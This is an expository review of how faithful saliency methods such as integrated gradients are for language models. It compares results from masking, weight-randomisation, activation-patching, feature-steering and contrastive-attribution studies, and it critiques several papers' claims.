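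Huang and Chan also point out that a method can do well on soft sufficiency by giving every word a high score. Saliency methods differ in the average size of their scores, so the test keeps more words for some methods than for others. On IMDb film reviews with Llama, it kept about 80 words per review with random scores and about 18 with integrated gradients. Random scores had the higher soft sufficiency, 0.132 compared with 0.089.

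Their correction raises every score to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 average 0.325. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5, so the test keeps two of the four tokens on average. Adjusting the scores this way makes the expected share of tokens kept the same for every method. In the comprehensiveness test, $\pi$ is the expected share removed. Huang and Chan varied $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, drew three random masks at each level, and reported the area under the curve.

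They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on two sets of film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, questions about stories, and biographies. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines the gradient of the logit with a smoothed form of attention and discards negative scores. The averages over the five datasets were:

| Model and test | IG | Gradient × input | Random | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
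| Llama, sufficiency | 0.331 | 0.329 | 0.379 | 0.401 |
| Llama, comprehensiveness | 0.872 | 0.974 | 1.078 | 1.115 |
| Mistral, sufficiency | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| Mistral, comprehensiveness | 0.373 | 0.401 | 0.548 | 0.491 |

Integrated gradients did worse than random scores in every row of the results table. Gradient × input matched random scores in one row. On Llama, random scores beat all the existing methods on both measures, and on Mistral they beat even Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness.

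Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads its reliance over many words, so random masking disrupts it more, but that wouldn't explain the Llama results. They also say that random scores perform poorly on the corrected measures, which they take as evidence that the measures don't simply reward evenly spread scores. This table contradicts their claim about random scores.

The comprehensiveness figures for Llama have a further problem. On the yes-or-no questions, random saliency scores reached a comprehensiveness of 2.381, so masking part of the text changed the prediction more than twice as much as masking all of it ($\Delta_0$). A Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so a ratio above 2 is possible only if $\Delta_0$ is below 0.5. For at least some questions, the model's answer to a blank input must therefore have been fairly close to its original answer. A blank input can favour "true" or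 "false" by accident, and dividing by a small $\Delta_0$ inflates the result. This dataset accounts for a large part of the Llama average.

### Why the same scores can beat random or lose to it

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the reviews and the yes-or-no questions, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time. They counted how often the predicted label flipped, so a higher flip rate is better for deletion and a lower one is better for insertion. These tests use only the order of the scores.

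| Model and test | IG | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, deletion (higher is better) | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| Llama, insertion (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.144 | 0.213 |
| Mistral, deletion (higher is better) | 0.252 | 0.260 | 0.238 |
| Mistral, insertion (lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.143 | 0.224 |

Both gradient methods now beat random in every row, clearly on insertion but only slightly on deletion. For integrated gradients on Llama, the deletion lead comes entirely from the yes-or-no questions, since random did slightly better on both sets of reviews.

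Part of the poor result under soft masking probably comes from treating the scores as probabilities. An integrated gradients score is a contribution to the target, which can be negative or greater than 1. The method gives no reason to think that a token with half the score of another should be kept half as often. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their measures give more weight to how well the scores work as probabilities than to how accurately they rank the tokens.

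Another of their experiments concerns attention. When some embeddings become zero, the attention heads redistribute their weights, which can disturb the prediction even if the missing tokens carried little information. Huang and Chan therefore stored the attention weights from the original text and reused them for the masked versions:

| Model and test, with fixed attention | IG | Gradient × input | Random | Grad-ELLM |
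|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sufficiency | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.482 | 0.566 |
| Llama, comprehensiveness | 0.511 | 0.523 | 0.466 | 0.500 |
| Mistral, sufficiency | 0.541 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.527 |
| Mistral, comprehensiveness | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.664 |

The gradient methods clearly beat random scores in three of the four rows. In the fourth, Mistral's comprehensiveness, integrated gradients and random scores are practically tied because random scores reached 1.031 on one set of reviews. Integrated gradients did better than random scores on the other four datasets.

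Both versions of the experiment use soft masking and differ only in how they treat attention. The change in results suggests that much of the earlier finding reflected how Llama and Mistral responded to the gaps left by masking. But a token can also matter by directing attention elsewhere, and a test with fixed attention weights misses that effect. Fixing the weights also puts the network in an artificial state, because it applies attention weights from one text to vectors from another.

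On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with attention free to change, the two measures gave conflicting results. Integrated gradients did better than random on sufficiency (0.601 versus 0.510) but had the lowest comprehensiveness of all eight methods (0.366, versus 0.377 for random).

### Other comparisons that include integrated gradients

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) used ordinary masking on several of the same models. Their method starts from the output vector of the predicted token and passes it back through a simplified, linear version of each layer. They ranked the tokens, replaced embeddings with zeros, and tracked the probability of the correct next token.

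Their "disruption" is the probability that remains after zeroing the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Their "recovery" is the probability after zeroing everything else, so higher is better. Both are areas under a curve, and the total is recovery minus disruption. On questions about a passage (SQuAD), for example, integrated gradients had a disruption of 17.92 and a recovery of 79.53, for a total of 61.61. The totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

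| Method | Factual completions | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Integrated gradients beat the random baseline and the other two gradient methods on all three tasks. Its lead was largest on questions about a passage, where the answer depends on a short span of text. On reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, integrated gradients and the new method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, both had much lower totals, but the new method kept a large lead. Average attention, which requires no gradients, beat integrated gradients on all three tasks.

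Across this model and four others (Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-7B), integrated gradients did better than the random baseline in ten of eleven combinations of model and dataset. The exception was with Qwen2.5-32B, where integrated gradients scored 9.10 and the random baseline scored 9.79. Gradient × input did worse than the random baseline in three of the eleven combinations. With Llama-2 on film reviews, its total was −18.54, compared with −1.18 for the random baseline.

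Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb reviews, as did Huang and Chan, but integrated gradients beat the random baseline in one paper and lost to it in the other. The two papers used different types of masking, and Jantsch and colleagues also used only reviews of 200 to 500 characters and left the instructions in the prompt intact. A claim that a method beats random on a model therefore means little without these details.

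A smaller comparison gave mixed results. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, fine-tuned three models to classify product reviews and hateful posts, then replaced the top-ranked tokens with blank spaces. They compared integrated gradients with two methods that rank tokens by how far each one moves the model's internal vectors along a few main directions. One finds these directions with principal component analysis (PCA), and the other, DMDINTEL, with a technique from fluid mechanics. The fall in accuracy, in percentage points, was:

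| Model and class | IG | PCA | DMDINTEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, negative reviews | 12.18 | 13.68 | 12.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, positive reviews | 15.17 | 18.67 | 19.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hateful posts | 50.66 | 56.88 | 45.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative reviews | 15.77 | 12.68 | 10.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, positive reviews | 19.07 | 26.15 | 25.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, hateful posts | 57.01 | 47.75 | 44.31 |
| Mistral-7B, negative reviews | 26.75 | 19.76 | 17.76 |
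| Mistral-7B, positive reviews | 8.48 | 20.26 | 21.66 |
| Mistral-7B, hateful posts | 34.79 | 51.19 | 44.53 |

PCA caused the largest fall in four rows, integrated gradients in three and DMDINTEL in two. Joshi and colleagues say that their method always came first or second, but on accuracy it came last in four rows. The table has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much of each fall would have happened if the missing words had been chosen at random.

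All three comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method, so their authors had little reason to find the best settings for integrated gradients. Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers that Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset, using the same measures on which they then reported its success. They did not tune integrated gradients this way. It took only about ten times as long as gradient × input on Llama (6.45 seconds compared with 0.63), which suggests that they used few steps.

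Aghababaei and colleagues' deletion curves suggest that using more steps might not have changed the results much. The choice of baseline is a more serious concern because it made a large difference in Enguehard's deletion tests, and a default baseline may suit the model badly. These comparisons are therefore better evidence of how integrated gradients performs as commonly run than of how well it can perform.

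### Does the model need to have seen masks in training?

Madsen and colleagues propose a stricter rule for masking tests. They call a set of scores faithful for a given kind of intervention if it meets two conditions. The first, "agreement", requires the scores to predict the effect of the intervention to within a chosen tolerance. The second, "validity", requires the model's training to have included inputs altered in the same way. Without such training, the test shows how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs, which is not a meaningful standard for judging the scores.

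Their diffusion model meets the validity condition for masks. During training, each token was masked with probability $t$, which varied between 0 and 1, so the model learned from texts with any share of their tokens masked. An ordinary decoder-only model never receives zero vectors in training. By this rule, the masking tests of Huang and Chan and of Jantsch and colleagues are invalid for every model they used. Jantsch and colleagues accept that zeroing embeddings may produce unnatural inputs. They checked their scores against a more careful kind of intervention, but only for attention heads, not input tokens.

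Guide Labs, the company that proposed the rule, has a commercial interest in it because it was presenting a model built to satisfy it. The rule also seems too strict as a general requirement. Replacing "companies" with "company" in a prompt produces an ordinary sentence, and the model's response is informative even if the model wasn't trained on swapped words. The rule is more convincing for masks and zero vectors, whose meaning a model can learn only from training. Huang and Chan's blank inputs illustrate the danger of using such inputs without that training, since they sometimes left the answer nearly unchanged.

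Training on masks also doesn't guarantee that a masking test shows what the model used. A model trained this way learns to make the best prediction it can from the remaining words. Suppose a prompt mentions Paris and France, and the model must predict which language people speak there. Masking "France" may have no effect, because "Paris" is enough to predict "French", even if the model relied on "France" when both words were present. Shilpika and colleagues' average over possible tokens has the same problem. In theory the two approaches give the same result, because a model that has learned to predict perfectly from masked texts gives the average prediction over all the words that could fill the gaps.

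Madsen and colleagues describe their conditions as a guarantee about particular questions, such as what happens when a given token is missing, not as a full account of how the network works.

### Removal effects and the original computation

If a method clearly beats random rankings on a deletion test, removing its top tokens changes that model's predictions, at least when they are removed in the same way. This can be all a developer needs to know. For example, a developer might want to know whether a film-review classifier's prediction would change without an actor's name, though they can also test this directly by deleting the name.

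Success on a deletion test is weaker evidence about how the model reached its prediction. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, the PCA ranking caused the largest fall in accuracy in four of nine cases, although it uses only how much each token changes the internal vectors and not the model's output. Words that change the vectors a great deal are often informative, so removing them lowers accuracy. A ranking can therefore succeed without tracing how the model got from those words to its answer.

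A deletion test uses only the model's outputs on altered texts, so no choice of mask lets it distinguish two programs that give the same output for every text. Camburu and colleagues' film-review program and the variant that looks up every phrase are such a pair. Any ranking of the words gets the same deletion results on both, even though only the variant uses "good" when a review also contains "nice". Telling them apart requires evidence from inside the program, which for a neural network means changing its weights or internal vectors.

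## Tests inside the network: randomised weights and direct interventions

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training. If a saliency method gives nearly the same scores after someone replaces those weights with random numbers, the scores can't be explaining what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this. The scores should change because the two models have almost nothing in common except their design, whereas in Ding and Koehn's distillation test they should stay the same between two models that supposedly work alike. Scores based only on a word's position could pass the distillation test but would fail this one.

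### Randomising image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues tested image classifiers, including the large Inception v3 network and small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They randomised the weights of the output layer, then those of the layer below it as well, and so on down to the first layer. At each stage they compared the new saliency scores with the original ones. In a second experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising each example.

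The vanilla gradient changed substantially in both experiments, and SmoothGrad changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. On a bone X-ray, its saliency maps for a trained network and a random one were virtually indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in an image without using a model.

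With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible in the saliency map after many layers had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original scores stayed high if signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

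The separate figures for signed and unsigned scores resulted from a dispute. An earlier workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had concluded that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. In a short reply, *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, attributed this finding to two choices in the analysis.

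One was taking absolute values, and the other was counting black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the weights. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their positions. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the image by random numbers produces. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. They stressed that this did not prove integrated gradients trustworthy.

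### Why noise passes the test

A method that outputs pure noise would easily pass a weight-randomisation test, because its scores for the original and randomised networks would be unrelated. Binder, Weber and colleagues proved a version of this for a common measure of image similarity in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Gradients in many image networks resemble noise, so gradient methods may do well on the test partly because of that noise, rather than because they are sensitive to what the network learned.

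Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, randomising the upper layers can't make the grass affect the prediction, so a faithful method should keep scoring it near zero. In a ResNet-34 image classifier, randomising a layer left the outputs correlated with the original ones, because connections that skip the layer still carried information past it. Transformers have similar connections, so the same caution applies.

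The randomisation test can also disagree with deletion tests. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation beat the vanilla gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomisation test's results also depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

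Sarpong and Commey argue that a method must pass the weight-randomisation test to count as an explanation, but that passing isn't enough. However, passing isn't strictly necessary if randomising the weights leaves the network's behaviour partly unchanged. Researchers can use the test to detect a method that ignores the model, but not to rank the methods that pass.

### Randomised text classifiers

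The input is not visible in saliency scores for text in the way it is for images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised the weights of a BERT classifier of film reviews from the top layer down. The median similarity between the integrated gradients scores before and after randomisation was close to zero. They explain that embeddings have no outlines comparable to those in images, and that positive and negative values cancel when a method adds up the scores within each embedding.

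Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, reached a less favourable result with BERT, RoBERTa and their distilled versions on four datasets. They took the top-scoring 25% of tokens from two models and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. They did this for two trained models that differed only in their random starting weights, and for a trained and an "untrained" model. The averages were:

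| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random choices of tokens would give about 14%. For the three gradient methods, training made little or no difference to the overlap.

However, Zafar and colleagues' "untrained" models kept the transformer's trained weights and randomised only the layers on top, so much of the overlap could be faithful. They also used unsigned norms, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues used signed sums. The two text studies therefore differ in the same way as the signed and unsigned results for images. Which tokens have large gradients seems to depend heavily on the lower layers and the input, while the signs depend more on the layers above.

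Zafar and colleagues also treat it as a failure that the saliency scores beat random scores in a deletion test on the untrained models. This objection is weaker, because a random output layer still computes its answer from the text, and a faithful method should find the tokens that change that answer.

Scores for larger units may be more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to score whole sentences in film reviews. In 53% of cases, two BERT models trained from different starting weights had exactly the same sentences in their top quarter.

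### Activation patching

Randomising the weights disrupts the whole network, so it can't reveal which part of the computation a prediction relied on. Activation patching changes one internal value at a time:

1. Choose two texts that differ in one relevant respect, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet".
2. Run the model on both and store its internal values, such as the output of each attention head.
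3. Run the model on the first text again, but replace one internal value with the corresponding value from the second text.
4. Measure the change in the target, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

If the target falls sharply, the replaced value carried information about the subject's number. Patching could also distinguish between Camburu and colleagues' two film-review programs, which no deletion test can do. In the program that looks up every phrase, replacing the result for "good" with a high enough rating would change the output. The other program stops at "nice" and never produces a result for "good", so there is nothing to replace.

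The patched-in value comes from a real text, which avoids the zero vectors used in many deletion tests. But the rest of the network is still processing the other text, so the combination may never occur naturally. As with deletion, replacing one of two heads that carry the same information may have no effect. A complete account would require patching every combination of components, and $n$ components have $2^n$ combinations (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka attribution*).

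### Estimating the effect of a patch from gradients

Even patching one value at a time takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 connections between its components, and each one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If $z$ is an internal value on the original text and $z'$ is its value on the other text, then replacing $z$ with $z'$ changes the target $F$ by approximately

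$$(z' - z) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}$$

This is gradient × input with a baseline, applied inside the network. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every connection.

Like input scores, the estimate fails when the target has levelled off. Suppose $F = 2\tanh(z)$, a curve that flattens out at 2, and $z$ is 3 on the original text and 0 on the other.

| How the effect is obtained | Change in the target |
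|---|---|
| Measured by patching | −1.99 |
| Gradient at the original value | −0.06 |
| Gradient at the replacement value | −6.00 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | −1.39 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | −1.93 |

At the original value, the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.02. Multiplying this slope by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −0.06, about 3% of the true effect. The slope at the replacement value is 2, which gives an estimate of −6, three times the true effect. Integrated gradients approaches the measured effect as the number of steps grows.

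Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far a patch moves the model's predictions from its original ones. Before any patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and a single-gradient estimate gives every component a score of zero. A developer can also train a model to have misleading gradients.

### Comparing the estimates with measured effects

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared both kinds of estimate with real patching. They used the scores to pick out a circuit, a small set of connections that is supposed to perform a task. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original text but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the other text. If $b$ is the full model's performance on the original text, $b'$ its performance on the other text, and $m$ the performance of the circuit,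 then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance. They aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the connections. On GPT-2 small, the results for six tasks were:

| Task | Example prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" | Both estimates level off at about 0.6, while patching exceeds 0.8 |
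| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both estimates exceed 0.8 but trail patching in circuits of up to 500 connections |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | Integrated gradients leads the single gradient by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital cities | "Tirana, the capital of" | Integrated gradients leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | The single gradient finds nothing useful until 1,000 connections, while integrated gradients does much better |
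| Categories | "diamonds, and other" | With KL divergence as the target, integrated gradients reaches full faithfulness at 2,000 connections, while the single gradient gets about halfway |

The model needs the connection from the embeddings to the first feedforward network to perform the agreement task. The single gradient scored this connection too low, while integrated gradients gave it a high score.

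Integrated gradients was better at finding important connections than at measuring each one. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects on every task, always higher than the single gradient's. But its numerical errors were not consistently smaller than the single gradient's, and its ranking of all the connections matched the measured ranking less well, with an advantage only among roughly the top 50.

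Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would probably be enough. The two texts usually differ by a word or so, which makes the path between them much shorter than a path from the zero vector. Averaging the gradients at the two ends worked about as well on every task except agreement. This is encouraging for token scores too, since they can also use a real alternative text as the baseline.

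A circuit can also resemble a known one without being faithful. Researchers had already mapped the indirect-object circuit by hand, and the smallest single-gradient circuit that contained at least 90% of its components had a faithfulness of zero. Token scores that highlight the expected words could likewise be unfaithful.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients again beat the single gradient wherever there was a visible difference. Hanna and colleagues lacked the computing power to include real patching for models of that size.

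### Later comparisons

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces a shared benchmark for finding circuits. The best results came from gradient-based estimates and from mask learning, which trains switches to turn off components while preserving the model's performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both helped.

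Arora and colleagues' method, a form of mask learning, leads the benchmark with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark covers four models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits score higher if they exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, so Arora and colleagues also measured how well very small circuits preserve the model's choice. On that measure, integrated gradients was close to their method and sometimes ahead of it. The methods mostly agreed about attention heads, but the weaker gradient methods made errors on the feedforward networks.

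They prove that after a single training step, their method's scores equal integrated gradients scores on average, and that further training improves on them. However, the method learns one set of scores for a whole task, while a saliency score explains a single prediction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that the benchmark scores whole attention heads and feedforward networks, which is a coarser test than scoring individual neurons.

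### What interventions add to a token ranking

In the indirect-object task, these methods can reveal more than a list of important tokens. On Hanna and colleagues' 1,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gives the correct name, such as "Mary", a logit that is on average 3.80 higher than that of the repeated name, such as "John". Replacing the second "John" with a new name, such as "Sally", shrinks the gap between "Mary" and "John" to 0.03. The gap therefore depends almost entirely on the repetition of "John", and a good token ranking would give the second "John" a high score.

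The ranking would not show how the network uses the repetition. By the chain rule, a token's gradient is the sum of its influence along every route through the network, and some attention heads in this task lower the preference for the correct answer. Suppose one route from "John" raises the preference for "Mary" by 5 and another lowers it by 2. The token's total is 3, the same as if a single route had raised the preference by 3. Patching the routes separately would reveal both effects.

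Interventions can also test whether two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuit for later years also worked for prices and number sequences. The circuit for categories reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital cities, but the circuit for capital cities reached only 0.20 on categories. Token rankings could hardly reveal such overlap, because the tasks' prompts contain different words.

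This kind of analysis needs many similar prompts and a matching alternative for each. For a single surprising prediction, ranking the tokens and then replacing the top few with other words is often more practical.

### Steering sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites one of a model's internal vectors as a combination of many features, most of which are zero for any given token. Researchers use these features because many are easier to interpret than the original numbers. To steer the model, they add a chosen amount to a feature, convert the result back into an internal vector, and run the rest of the model from there.

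Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used steering to check saliency scores for features in GPT-2 small. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to judge film reviews from the features. They then scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's output, averaged over 2,000 sentences. Finally, they steered each of 116 commonly active features and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the steering effects, with an asterisk where the result is statistically significant:

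| Classifier and method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear: the classifier's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network: integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network: gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three saliency methods share a row because they are mathematically identical for a linear classifier. A correlation of 0.28 is weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in the ranks. None of the saliency methods reliably predicted whether increasing a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful".

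Averaging SHAP scores across sentences caused part of the problem with direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared the scores for individual sentences with the effect of setting each active feature to zero. The correlation with the direction of the effect was weak but positive, at 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network. With averaged scores, it was −0.31 and −0.44.

SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another much more closely than with the steering effects. Their correlations for the neural network ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

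The scores were also better at detecting additions than removals. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activation had changed outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance.

The steering results have an important weakness, because the scores explain the added classifier's output, while steering changes the relative probabilities that GPT-2 itself assigns to two words. A feature could affect only one of these outputs, so a score could be faithful to the classifier and still fail to predict the steering effect. The study also covers only one layer of one small model.

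Its results are about internal features, so they support only indirect conclusions about input tokens. Agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients on a prompt is weak evidence that either has found the tokens behind a prediction. The sign of a token's score needs a separate check, such as replacing the word and running the model again.

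## What is being explained when a model generates text

A film-review classifier makes a single prediction for each review, so it is clear which prediction a saliency score should explain. A language model writes its response token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of "The dog is black." and the model writes "Le chien est noir." The model predicts "noir" from both the English prompt and the three French words it has already written. A high score for "est" may be accurate for that prediction, but a user who asks why the model wrote "noir" probably wants to know how the prompt led to it.

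The user may also want to know why the model chose one word over another, which parts of the prompt made the whole response likely, or how information from the prompt reached the answer through the text in between. Scores computed to answer one of these questions can mislead someone who is asking another.

### Why the model chose one word over another

GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022) point out in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last token, here "from". That token matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

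Their solution is to explain the difference between two outputs. If $q_t$ is the model's output for the token it predicted and $q_f$ its output for an alternative, called the foil, contrastive gradient × input is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial (q_t - q_f)}{\partial x_i}$$

The input word that supports "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". Logits and log-probabilities give the same contrastive scores because the term that depends on the whole vocabulary cancels out.

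In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb must agree with "sketch", and "lights" is an attractor. With invented gradient × input scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Score for "doesn't" | Score for "don't" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sketch | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| of | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| lights | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

Explaining "doesn't" alone ranks "lights" as the most important word, because in this example "lights" makes both the right and the wrong verb more likely. Explaining the difference between the two verbs' scores instead ranks "sketch" first and shows that "lights" favoured the wrong verb.

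Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. They wrote rules to find the earlier word that determines which one is grammatical, then averaged the reciprocal of its saliency rank, so a score of 1 means it always ranked first. On GPT-2, for sentences like the one about the sketch, contrast raised the score of gradient × input from 0.37 to 0.63, compared with 0.49 for random saliency scores. For sentences like "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the deciding word comes immediately before the prediction, contrast lowered it from 0.98 to 0.51. Gradient × input without contrast may do well there more because it tends to score the last token highly than because it is sensitive to grammar.

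The average gain across all grammatical patterns was modest, from 0.58 to 0.64 on GPT-2 and from 0.57 to 0.59 on the larger GPT-Neo. Random scores reached 0.58 and 0.59. Like other agreement tests, this one measures plausibility. The results were mixed when GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, as one would expect if the model relied on something else in those cases.

Ten machine-learning students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured, making 4,000 guesses in total. Their accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Across the two methods tested, contrast added about 1.5 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. When GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, students shown contrastive scores were right 52% of the time, barely above chance.

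A contrast is most natural when a model makes a mistake and the user knows what it should have written. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used contrasts to study failures of small Qwen3 models, with AttnLRP instead of plain gradients. In each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on course. They found a clear pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, but only 17–21% in instruction following, coding and agentic tasks. Many failures develop over several steps, so there may be no single wrong token to explain.

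One prompt told the model not to use commas, but the smallest model wrote one anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction had almost no influence against writing a comma in that model, but had a clear influence against it in a larger one. Tan and colleagues judged that the token scores could be used to see what had gone wrong in most of the cases they analysed outside mathematics. Masking about two of the top tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from the wrong word, which supports the scores independently of that judgement.

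Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ was about 1.4 and then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Scores for the tokens in the problem can't show where a calculation inside the network went wrong.

### Five choices behind a score

Choosing a foil settles which number to explain but leaves other choices open. Giang Nguyen lists five in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* and calls a full set of them an attribution contract:

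| Choice | In the translation example |
|---|---|
| Score | The logit, log-probability or probability of the output |
| Conditioning | Whether "Le chien est" stays fixed |
| Output | "noir" or the whole French sentence |
| Process | Writing from left to right, or filling in masked tokens in stages as diffusion models do |
| Eligible features | Which tokens can receive a score |

In Nguyen's illustration, integrated gradients explains "noir" in two ways. If every earlier token can receive a score, the scores concentrate on "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt tokens can receive scores and the French words stay fixed, the scores concentrate on "black". A third version explains the whole French sentence using only the prompt.

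Fixed words stay in the model's input but don't change along the path from the baseline, so they score zero. They can still carry information from the prompt. For example, the model writes "noir" instead of the feminine "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and "chien" is there only because the prompt mentioned a dog. Holding "chien" fixed excludes this indirect influence from the score of "dog".

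Nguyen measured how much the choice of eligible tokens matters on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. Integrated gradients, with a zero baseline, explained the logit of each token in the answer. Ignoring signs, the scores were divided as follows:

| Part of the context | Share of the scores |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
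| The system prompt | 10% |
| Formatting tokens that mark the parts of the chat | 36% |

Much of the last share went to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which is an attention sink.

A user could easily conclude from these figures that the question mattered less than the model's own words. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a developer might find an invented fact in a summary, see that the preceding words of the summary have the highest scores, and decide that the source document played no part. But the scores only show which tokens helped predict the next one. To find the part of the document that led to the invented fact, the developer has to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document.

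That second calculation can also change the ranking of the prompt tokens. In the experiment, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared just over half of their top five tokens. The order changed because holding the answer generated so far constant alters the path that integrated gradients follows. Gradient × input would have kept the same order.

The 29% figure applies to short answers and one baseline. A longer response contains more of the model's own tokens, so their share could be quite different.

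### When the network changes its route along the path

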